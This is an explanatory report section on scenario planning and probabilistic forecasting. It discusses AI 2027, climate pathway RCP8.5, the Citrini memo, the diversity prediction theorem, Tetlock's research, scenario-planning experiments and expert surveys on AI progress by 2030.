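The *AI 2027* team hoped for competing scenarios as well as criticism, and offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative. Lifland was disappointed by how few exciting ones appeared, given how many people read the original. The team has since published another scenario of its own, *AI 2040*. But the detail in *AI 2027* gave opponents specific claims to dispute, and the joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor might not exist without it. In a footnote in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the team denies hoping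 for a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

A scenario can dominate even without a plot or characters, as one did in climate research. Around 2011, modelling teams published four standard pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100 so that researchers could compare results. Each is named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, assumes a large population, slow income growth, slow improvement in energy technology and no climate policy.

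RCP8.5 was near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual". This was partly understandable, because the other three pathways had lower emissions and their modellers had assumed climate policies. Strong warming is also convenient for researchers because its effects are easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather.

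The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that the RCP8.5 emissions pathway would require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They expected existing policies to lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total CO2 emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's total, and argued that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century.

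Both sides can be right about their own period, because pathways that differ enormously by 2100 can be nearly the same in 2020. Someone designing a sea wall also has good reason to consider an extreme case. The harm came from the label, which led people to describe studies of RCP8.5 as studies of what would happen if nobody acted.

Readers mistook RCP8.5, which described a high-emission future, for a description of the expected one. Readers of *AI 2027* made a different mistake. Kokotajlo and colleagues did choose the year they thought most likely, but readers took it as certain.

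### The Citrini memo

Readers had less excuse for treating *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* as a forecast, because the investment research firm Citrini Research called it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface. Citrini published it on Sunday, February 22, 2026, as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

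In the memo, the crisis happens because AI works well. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut more jobs. AI spending keeps growing even as demand falls, because it replaces spending on staff. One company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall. The memo is full of concrete detail, including invented Bloomberg headlines about real companies and a product manager who goes from earning $180,000 to driving for Uber for $45,000.

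Share prices fell on the Monday. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, reports that the Dow Jones lost more than 800 points and calls the memo the primary reason. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) also blames it for falls in technology and financial shares. But TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* notes that the financial media mostly blamed the fall on President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs, though its writer thought fear of AI did more of the damage. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

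Bloomberg's wording fits the evidence best. The timing makes some effect plausible, especially in a market that had already been through several waves of selling over AI, but a fall in the whole index can't separate the memo's effect from that of the tariffs. A better test would compare the companies Citrini named, such as DoorDash and American Express, with similar companies it didn't name. Even a clear result would show only that the memo moved prices, not that investors believed it, since they may have sold because they expected others to believe it.

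The memo also drew replies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Citadel Securities accused the memo's authors of ignoring basic macroeconomics. Bloch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, uses the memo's format and dates but begins with unemployment at 3.1%. Bloch calls the memo internally consistent but objects that its assumptions about how economies respond to cheaper technology have been wrong for two centuries. Citrini had anticipated this objection, arguing that earlier inventions created jobs only people could do, whereas AI can learn the new jobs too.

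Readers can choose between the two memos by checking their assumptions, but not by vividness, since both are easy to picture. Citrini supplied some dates for checking. In its version of October 2026, American job openings fall below 5.5 million and the software company ServiceNow announces that it will cut 15% of its staff.

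## Do people judge better with several models or scenarios than with one?

Citrini's memo and Bloch's reply give opposite pictures of the American economy in 2028, and reading both seems intuitively safer than reading one. Some simple mathematics supports this intuition for numerical predictions, within limits. For scenarios, the evidence is a handful of experiments with conflicting results, and in one famous study of forecasting, a scenario exercise made the better forecasters worse.

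### What averaging guarantees

Suppose several models predict the same number. Let s be one model's prediction, c the average of all the predictions and θ (theta) the true value. Then:

(c − θ)² = mean of (s − θ)² − mean of (s − c)²

The squared error of the average prediction equals the average squared error of the individual predictions minus their variance, which measures how widely they spread around their own average. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem, where "diversity" means only that variance.

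The proof uses the fact that each error, s − θ, is the sum of s − c and c − θ. Squaring that sum and averaging over the models gives the variance, plus (c − θ)², plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero.

For example, three models predict that an event will happen in 2028, 2032 and 2045, and it happens in 2031.

| Prediction | Error in years | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
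|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | −3 | 9 | 49 |
| 2032 | +1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2045 | +14 | 196 | 100 |
| Mean: 2035 | +4 | 68.7 | 52.7 |

The average prediction, 2035, has a squared error of 16, which is the models' average squared error (68.7) minus the variance of their predictions (52.7). Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the models' average squared error. Someone who doesn't know which models are more accurate can therefore expect a smaller squared error from averaging the predictions than from picking one at random.

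*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that this advantage holds for any strictly convex measure of error, not just squared error. Roughly, a measure is strictly convex if each further year of error adds more to the total than the last. But the harm from a wrong prediction doesn't always grow this way. If only predictions within two years of the event are useful, the average of 2035 is useless, while a model picked at random has a one in three chance of being the 2032 model, which is close enough.

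The theorem also doesn't show that the average beats the best model. The 2032 model has a squared error of 1, compared with 16 for the average, but it is hard to know beforehand which model is best. With these numbers, relying on one model has a lower expected error than averaging only if the planner is more than 85% sure of having picked the best one, assuming that the other two are equally likely mistakes.

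Nor does it follow that more diversity is better. If the last model had said 2060 instead of 2045, the variance would have risen from 52.7 to 202.7, but the average would have moved to 2040 and its squared error would have risen from 16 to 81. The new prediction adds more error than diversity. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on LessWrong, objects to a related inference, that the theorem obliges people to give up their own opinion for the average one. It compares the average with a typical member of the group, so somebody with good reason to think they are better than typical can stick to their own estimate. (Plenty of people believe this about themselves, of course.)

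Page is also known for a bolder result, published with Lu Hong in 2004 and summarized as "diversity trumps ability", in which a randomly chosen team of problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals. The result assumes that the best individuals are all copies of one imperfect solver, so they get stuck in the same places and a hundred of them achieve no more than one. It also assumes that the random team is large enough to include solvers who can get past those places. These assumptions nearly guarantee that the random team wins, but few real committees satisfy them, so the result is a poor reason to prefer a varied panel of AI forecasters to an able one.

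### Models that share a mistake

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. Page's slides give a formula for the expected squared error of an average of n predictions:

B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n

B is the models' average bias, Var is the average variance of their errors, and Cov is the average covariance, which measures how much the errors rise and fall together. Only the middle term shrinks toward zero as n grows. Suppose the models have no bias and each has an expected squared error of 100, which corresponds to being off by about ten years.

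| Number of models | Independent errors (Cov = 0) | Overlapping errors (Cov = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 73 |
| 10 | 10 | 64 |
| 100 | 1 | 60 |

When the models' errors overlap, the average of a hundred models is still off by nearly eight years. If every model were also biased by five years in the same direction, every number in the table would rise by 25, the square of five.

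AI forecasts often rely on the same evidence. Many extrapolate METR's time horizons, so if METR's tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work, averaging twenty such forecasts will even out differences in how people extrapolated but won't remove the error they share. Adding a worse model built on different evidence can help more than adding another similar one. Suppose a model has an expected squared error of 100. Averaging it with an equally good model whose errors are 90% correlated with its own reduces the expected squared error to 95, while averaging it with a model whose expected squared error is 200 but whose errors are independent reduces it to 75. So a planner with three extrapolations from METR's chart would probably learn more from a historian of electricity than from a fourth extrapolation.

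### Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs

The largest study of whether people forecast better with many ideas than with one is psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts over nearly 20 years. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the experts divided their confidence among them.

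Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. A forecaster who always answers with the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

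The experts predicted only slightly better than a baseline that gives every outcome the same probability. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple rules that extended the recent past, and far worse than proper statistical models. This result counts against the claim that many models always beat one, because a single formula, applied consistently, did better than experts who could draw on everything they had learned.

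Experience and working in their own field made little difference to the experts' accuracy, but their style of thinking mattered. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and combine them. Foxes did better on both measures. The styles also showed in the experts' vocabulary. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* mentions that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however".

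Foxes also learned more from surprises. After an unexpected result, they revised their estimates by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs revised theirs by 19%. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 30%, a fox would have gone down to about 50% and a hedgehog to about 70%.

This is a correlation between a habit of mind and accuracy. Foxes may forecast well because they use several models, or because they are cautious and willing to admit mistakes, so giving a hedgehog more models might not help. Tetlock's experts, including the foxes, also rarely allowed for the possibility that their whole way of seeing a question was wrong. Suppose an expert's theory makes an event 90% likely, the rival theory makes it 30% likely, and the expert is 70% sure of their own. The expert should answer 72% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30%), but most of Tetlock's experts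 would have said 90%.

When forecasts were averaged, hedgehogs did about as well as foxes. The average fox forecast was more accurate than about 70% of individual foxes, while the average hedgehog forecast was more accurate than 95% of hedgehogs. Hedgehogs made larger errors, but in more varied directions, so more of the error cancelled, as the theorem allows. An organisation can therefore get much the same benefit from several stubborn people as from one flexible person who uses several models, provided that the stubborn people hold different models and somebody combines their answers.

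### How scenarios confused the better forecasters

Tetlock also gave some of his experts a scenario exercise. One question, around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, was whether Canada would break up. The experts judged the two basic outcomes and also many detailed routes to each, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness.

The probabilities for the basic question added up to 1, as they should. The probabilities for the detailed scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. The foxes were good at seeing how each scenario could come true, so they gave each one a substantial probability. The conjunction fallacy works in a similar way.

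Scaling the probabilities down until they add up to 1 fixes them only if the exercise inflated every outcome by the same proportion. An expert might start with a 30% chance of a break-up and a 70% chance of unity. The exercise then describes four ways to break up, which the expert puts at 15% each, and two ways to stay together, at 49% each. The total is 158%. After rescaling, the chance of a break-up is 60/158, or 38%, which is eight points higher than at the start because the exercise described more ways for it to happen. Tetlock's foxes did rescale, but they ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

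Collins concludes that the exercise confused the foxes and did not make the hedgehogs more open-minded. Scenario planners could fairly reply that many of them never ask for probabilities. Not asking avoids probabilities that add up to an impossible total, but a manager who has just read four stories about a stock-market crash and one about steady growth may still worry too much about crashes.

Careful instruction might prevent the problem. In a later series of forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped to run, some volunteers were trained in scenario development and others in probabilistic reasoning. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the scenario training took less than an hour a year and covered assumptions, drivers of change, and best and worst cases, but it also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Collins calls the training programme as a whole a rare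 exception to the general difficulty of training people out of their biases, which doesn't show that scenarios in particular helped.

### Experiments on scenario planning

The tendency that distorted the foxes' probability estimates may be useful elsewhere. Schoemaker, who worked with Shell's planners in the early 1980s, argues in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that scenarios work by setting one bias against another. People are usually too sure of their forecasts, and a detailed story counteracts this by making an unfamiliar future seem more likely than it is.

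One researcher tested the effect of scenarios on business students, who forecast figures such as a firm's market share or profit margin and gave a range around each forecast. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, report that the ranges became wider after the students had used scenarios. There was no control group, so some of the widening may have come simply from thinking about the question again. Wider ranges are also not necessarily better. Going from 8–12% to 5–15% is an improvement if a manager's "90% certain" ranges usually contain the truth only half the time, but it just makes the forecast vaguer if the ranges were already about right.

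Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996. In their study, psychology students forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population up to five decades ahead. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results might differ because one study had no control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew their subjects better.

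Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied a different weakness, the framing bias: people often choose differently when the same option is described by its possible gains rather than its possible losses. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. The comparison with other tools is a strength, because any structured exercise might make students think harder. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have just completed an elaborate exercise have an obvious reason to think it helped.

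Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops for American transport agencies, with invited experts rather than students as participants. The experts, who included company heads and government planners, assessed real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The organisers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. The experts answered a questionnaire a few days before the workshop. They spent the morning of the workshop deciding which investments would be useful or wasteful in their assigned scenario, then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch they heard from the other groups, discussed which investments were useful across the scenarios, and answered it a final time.

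| What the researchers measured | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements at "highly certain", workshop 1 | 46% | 46% |
| Average confidence, workshop 2 | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Least flexible investment strategy, workshop 3 | 65% | 50% |
| Second most flexible strategy, workshop 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible strategy, workshop 3 | 7% | 11% |

Overall confidence hardly changed, which agrees with neither Schoemaker's finding nor Kuhn and Sniezek's. But 55% of individual judgements changed in the first workshop, and 69% in the second. Some of these changes are probably noise, since people rarely answer a long questionnaire identically twice, and the second workshop used a finer scale, on which small changes show up more often. There was no control group, so the amount of noise is unknown.

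The morning sessions give the best evidence on the danger of having only one scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were against the investment, compared with 53% of all changes. So within a few hours, a single scenario that the experts hadn't chosen shifted their judgements of real projects to fit it better. Some of this shift may come from a wish to be consistent, since the experts had helped to decide what counted as useful. Experts who had been completely certain changed 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall.

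Scenario planners would hope for this move towards flexible strategies, because an agency that sets money aside for ports in general can still decide later which port to expand. But the result should be discounted somewhat. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people, who each rated 13 types of infrastructure. The questionnaire also indicated which strategies were more flexible, and after a day discussing uncertainty the experts could probably guess which answer looked wise. Half of the answers still favoured the least flexible strategy.

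Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, find that most of the scenario planning literature explains how to do it and asserts that it works, but rarely gives robust evidence of how the recommended steps produce the results. The European Environment Agency gathered 52 pieces of research that evaluate scenarios, but still said there was a shortage of such work. It also said that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they are irrelevant or if nobody important supports them, much as Wack found at Shell. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenarios counter tunnel vision and anchoring (staying too close to one's first assumption) is mixed. One field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may have more time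 and money for it.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop intelligence analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.

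The table is useful for spotting evidence that doesn't favor any hypothesis over the others. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the work that Claude leads is consistent with all four lenses described earlier, so it would get the same mark in every column and the analyst could set it aside. The method is less useful for weighing the remaining evidence. Three weak objections to one hypothesis can look worse than one fatal objection to another, and an analyst can mistake two reports from the same informant for independent evidence.

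Tests with professionals have been disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that the method reduced the bias towards a favoured explanation only in people without professional experience of analysis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared British analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who used no particular method. Both groups estimated the probabilities of several hypotheses in a problem with a known correct answer. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent.

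Mandel and colleagues reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging the adjusted answers across analysts. This calculation takes seconds and helped more than the training did, which suggests that several views are more useful when a formula combines them than when one person has to weigh them all.

### What several models cost

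Giving models equal weight reduces accuracy when some are better than others. Suppose one model is typically off by two years and another by ten, with independent errors and no bias. Their expected squared errors are 4 and 100. A plain average has an expected squared error of 26, more than six times that of the better model alone. The best weighting gives the worse model only about 4%. A planner who gives both models the same space in a report because that feels fair is in effect taking the plain average. But hardly anyone knows how good each model of AI is, and people who are sure that the other side's model deserves only 4% tend to be hedgehogs, who interpret everything through one big idea.

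Averaging also does badly in the earlier case, where one camp expects a transformation in 2030 and another expects it in 2070. If the two dates are equally likely, choosing 2050 gives an expected squared error of 400, compared with 800 for picking one of the two at random, but the planner is certain to be wrong by 20 years.

People who see several possibilities may put off acting. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* reports experiments in which people who came up with more than one explanation for something became more willing to delay a decision and look for information, which the researchers count as a benefit. Delay helps if the information is on its way, but not if the competing curves of AI progress look almost alike for the next eight months and a law takes a year to pass. The experiments also showed a nearly opposite danger, that people with several good explanations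 can feel they don't need more data and stop checking because they can already explain everything.

That last problem becomes serious once events start to happen. Suppose the owner of the three models from the beginning counts a model as right if the event it predicts comes within three years of its date. Together the models cover 18 of the 24 years from 2025 to 2048, so the owner can claim success in three quarters of those years while knowing almost nothing. The claim is legitimate only if the owner said beforehand how much to trust each model, because then a success for the 2045 model would count against someone who had given it a weight of 5%.

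Experts can explain away a failed prediction even with only one model. Tetlock recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) that American advisers on the left and the right found bizarre ways to justify their wrong predictions about the end of the Soviet Union. He called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that they would learn nothing whatever happened. The experts he studied later said that they had nearly been right, or that their mistake was the right one to make because it was safer. Few of them accepted the same excuse from their rivals. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defences, the hedgehogs still scored worse than the foxes.

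### Does any of this apply to forecasts about AI?

None of the experiments above asked people to forecast AI. The transport workshops come closest in one respect, because they involved real experts and decisions lasting decades, but those experts knew a good deal about how roads and ports work. Tetlock could score the answers to his questions, and people could in principle learn from their mistakes. The same is true of forecasts of next year's benchmark results. An organisation could randomly give forecasters no scenario, one scenario or four, and find out within a year which group had done best. The result might not apply to questions about superintelligence.

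The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a related question, whether prolonged exposure to a rival view of AI changes people's forecasts. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to read, debate and forecast over eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The groups had come to understand each other's arguments quite well, but their estimates had hardly moved.

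## Should AI scenarios be given probabilities?

After eight weeks of debate, one group in that experiment still put the chance of the same catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The probability a planner is given for an AI scenario may therefore depend more on whom they ask than on anything known about AI. Many scenario planners give no probabilities for this reason. Their critics reply that readers will then supply their own, probably with less thought.

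Organisations that study AI have taken both sides. The OECD and the British Government Office for Science give no probabilities for their scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked more than 500 people how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress are by 2030.

### What can go wrong with a number

An insurer can base the probability of a house fire on records of millions of houses. No comparable records exist for AGI, so a 14% chance of rapid AI progress summarises opinions, even though it looks like the insurer's figure. Sarma and colleagues add that too few AI forecasts have reached their target dates for anyone to check how well calibrated the forecasters are.

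Probabilities can also lead planners to prepare for too few scenarios. If a department reads that steady progress has a 50% chance, a slowdown 30% and an acceleration 20%, it may plan only for steady progress and have a 50% chance of preparing for the wrong future. Sarma and colleagues would rather planners looked for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has prepared for. They think planning for inconvenient futures often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

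This advice still involves some judgment of probability. "Plausible" means something like "not too improbable", and a department that can prepare for only three scenarios needs some reason to exclude a fourth.

Sarma and colleagues also complain that a probability alone gives officials little help. Officials who learn that an event has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how AI timelines would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy.

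### The climate argument of 2001

Climate researchers had this dispute first. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published a large set of emissions scenarios and declined to call any of them the most likely. Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

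Part of the difficulty is that emissions depend on what people decide. A scientist can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, because the atmosphere's response doesn't depend on those decisions. Telling a government the probability that it will cut emissions is stranger, since the government may change its mind after reading the estimate. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, start from the premise that policy decisions will strongly influence whether the world prevents dangerous climate change. One compromise is to give probabilities for the consequences of each emissions pathway and leave the choice of pathway to governments.

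But when scenario writers leave out probabilities, the people who use the scenarios end up adding them. In the same month as Grubler and Nakicenovic's reply, climate modellers who wanted a probability distribution for future warming had to weight each emissions scenario, and they treated all 35 as equally likely. That is also a probability judgement, and it depends on how many scenarios people happened to write.

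The same thing would happen with the British AI scenarios of 2026. Two have slow progress, two have moderate progress and one has a take-off, so a reader who treats them as equally likely gives take-off a 20% chance. If the office had written a second take-off scenario, that chance would have risen to 33% without any new evidence about AI. Equal weights would also give a 25% chance to the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, although AI had passed its 2030 level in software by early 2026.

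Assigning probabilities to scenarios matters most when some are much more dangerous than others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance by 2030 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities and rapid progress had a 10% chance, the overall risk would be about 0.17%, and more than half of it would come from rapid progress. If rapid progress had only a 0.1% chance, it would contribute about 1% of the risk.

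A planner who considers only the most likely scenario would miss most of the danger in the first calculation, while one who gives every scenario equal attention would waste a lot of effort in the second. Both calculations need only a rough estimate, such as whether the chance of rapid progress is closer to one in ten or one in a thousand. The objection about false precision is therefore a better argument for using rough ranges than for using no numbers.

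### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) has the most recent figures by group. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts from industry and policy organisations, superforecasters and the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each scenario in the survey describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people have adopted it. AI counts as able to do something only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

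| Scenario | Research | Freelance software jobs | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Half of those that take an experienced person a day | Can unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Almost all of those that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | Completes years of research in months or days | Outperforms every freelancer | Can help in any home or factory |

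*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, gives the AI experts' forecasts for moderate and rapid progress only as a combined figure.

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 38% | 62%, together with rapid | |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
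| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These averages are surprisingly close, but people within each group disagreed widely. The middle half of AI experts gave slow progress a probability between 16.5% and 60%. Karger and colleagues checked that each person's probabilities added up to 100% and asked people to revise any that didn't, which avoids the inflated totals that Tetlock found.

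Respondents to this survey judged which scenario an expert panel would consider the best overall match, not which would come true in full, because AI might progress rapidly in some areas and slowly in others. Progress is already uneven. AI's time horizon in software is now longer than the day-long jobs in the slow scenario, while household robots remain much less capable.

The "best match" wording also means that the slow scenario covers any slower outcome. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that this scenario, which the institute had used in an earlier survey, is extremely ambitious. Somebody who expects no useful household robots before 2040 would still have to choose it. So 38.6% is the economists' probability for all outcomes closer to "slow" than to "moderate", rather than their probability of robots that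 unload dishwashers.

A worse problem with the earlier survey is that its report said the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, when the experts had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why the two numbers can differ. An expert might think that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Their answer should then be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. At least one respondent admitted misreading the question.

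In the institute's corrected report, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress. These figures are not comparable with the economists' 14% and 38.6%, because the economists answered a different question.

The institute had a decent reason for the awkward wording. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. titotal accepts this and suggests asking both kinds of question, one to learn what the experts believe and one that can be scored.

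Even good scenario probabilities may be of little use for some decisions. Karger and colleagues calculated that not knowing whether AI progress will be rapid accounted for only about 5% of economists' and AI experts' uncertainty about economic growth. Most of the rest was uncertainty about how the economy would grow within a given scenario. The median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s after rapid progress, compared with 2.5% overall, but gave a range of 1% to 7% within the rapid scenario. A finance ministry that knew which scenario was coming would still know rather little about growth. The calculation combined slow with moderate progress and capped growth at 10%, so it may understate the difference that extreme outcomes would make. In the catastrophe forecasts, by contrast, the risk was about twelve times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

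### Forecasting levels

An earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), avoided the problem of matching the world to a story by asking how many years it would take before AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid for, at least as well as a typical person. The questions covered both collections of specialised systems and single systems with broad abilities. The questionnaire was completed by 164 attendees of three AI conferences held in 2018.

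| Share of paid tasks | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, specialised systems | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years |
| 90%, specialised systems | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 90%, one broad system | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years |
| 99%, specialised systems | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years |
| 99%, one broad system | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |

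Any world in which specialised systems can do 90% of tasks must also have passed 50%, so a planner can subtract one forecast from another. By 2028, the median respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching half of all tasks and a 10% chance of reaching 90%. That leaves a 50% chance of staying below half, 40% of landing between half and 90%, and 10% of going further. These probabilities can't overlap or add up to more than 100%. (Subtracting medians is crude, since the median person may differ from one question to the next.)

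The survey also had weaknesses. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked directly what share of tasks AI could do in ten years, the median answer was 60%, which fits poorly with only an even chance of reaching 50%. Respondents recruited at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were less uncertain than the others. The share of tasks AI can do also doesn't indicate who controls it or whether it is safe, which is why planners write scenarios.

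### Turning scenarios into questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021; first published in *Foreign Affairs*, October 2020), Tetlock and the prediction expert J. Peter Scoblic propose a way to use scenarios and probabilities together. They object to using either alone because scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts give too narrow a one (quoted in Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020). A forecaster can give a scorable probability for next year's chip exports, but not for "a dangerous AI race".

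In their method, planners first write several scenarios and ask what would happen in the next year or two if the world were moving towards each one. They turn the answers into clusters of short questions and give these to forecasters. As the forecasts change and events settle the questions, the planners revise how likely they think each scenario is.

Most of the skill is in choosing the questions. The slides *Strategic Foresight* (2021) recommend wording each question so precisely that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. A question should also be diagnostic, meaning its answer is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. "Will companies spend more on AI next year?" is a poor question if spending rises in every scenario. A cluster of questions should also cover varied subjects, so that one unimportant event doesn't carry too much weight.

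The Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried a simplified version on its forecasting platform, Foretell. The center's *Future Indices* describes choosing measurable quantities that bear on broad ideas such as "U.S.-China tensions", then combining the forecasts. This is hard because what people can measure differs from what they want to know. Two forecasters may also give the same number for opposite reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attribute the rapid building of data centres to a bubble, while others expect AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically without more staff. A question about revenue per employee might separate these views, which a question about data centres could hardly do.

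METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast after certain hypothetical results, such as AI matching top human researchers on research tasks by 2027. They stated in advance how such results would change their beliefs, which makes it harder to explain the results away if they occur.

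### A worked update

Planners can also use Bayes' rule to calculate how far an observation should change their minds. They multiply each scenario's earlier probability by the chance of the observation if that scenario is true, then divide each result by the sum of the results.

In an example with invented figures, there are three scenarios for 2030: AI progress slows (30% probability), continues at its recent pace (50%) or accelerates (20%). The short-term question is whether an independent evaluator will report by the end of 2027 that an AI system completes half of a set of software projects that each take a person a month. The answer turns out to be yes.

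| | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 30% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of a yes in this scenario | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Probability after | 8% | 51% | 41% | 100% |

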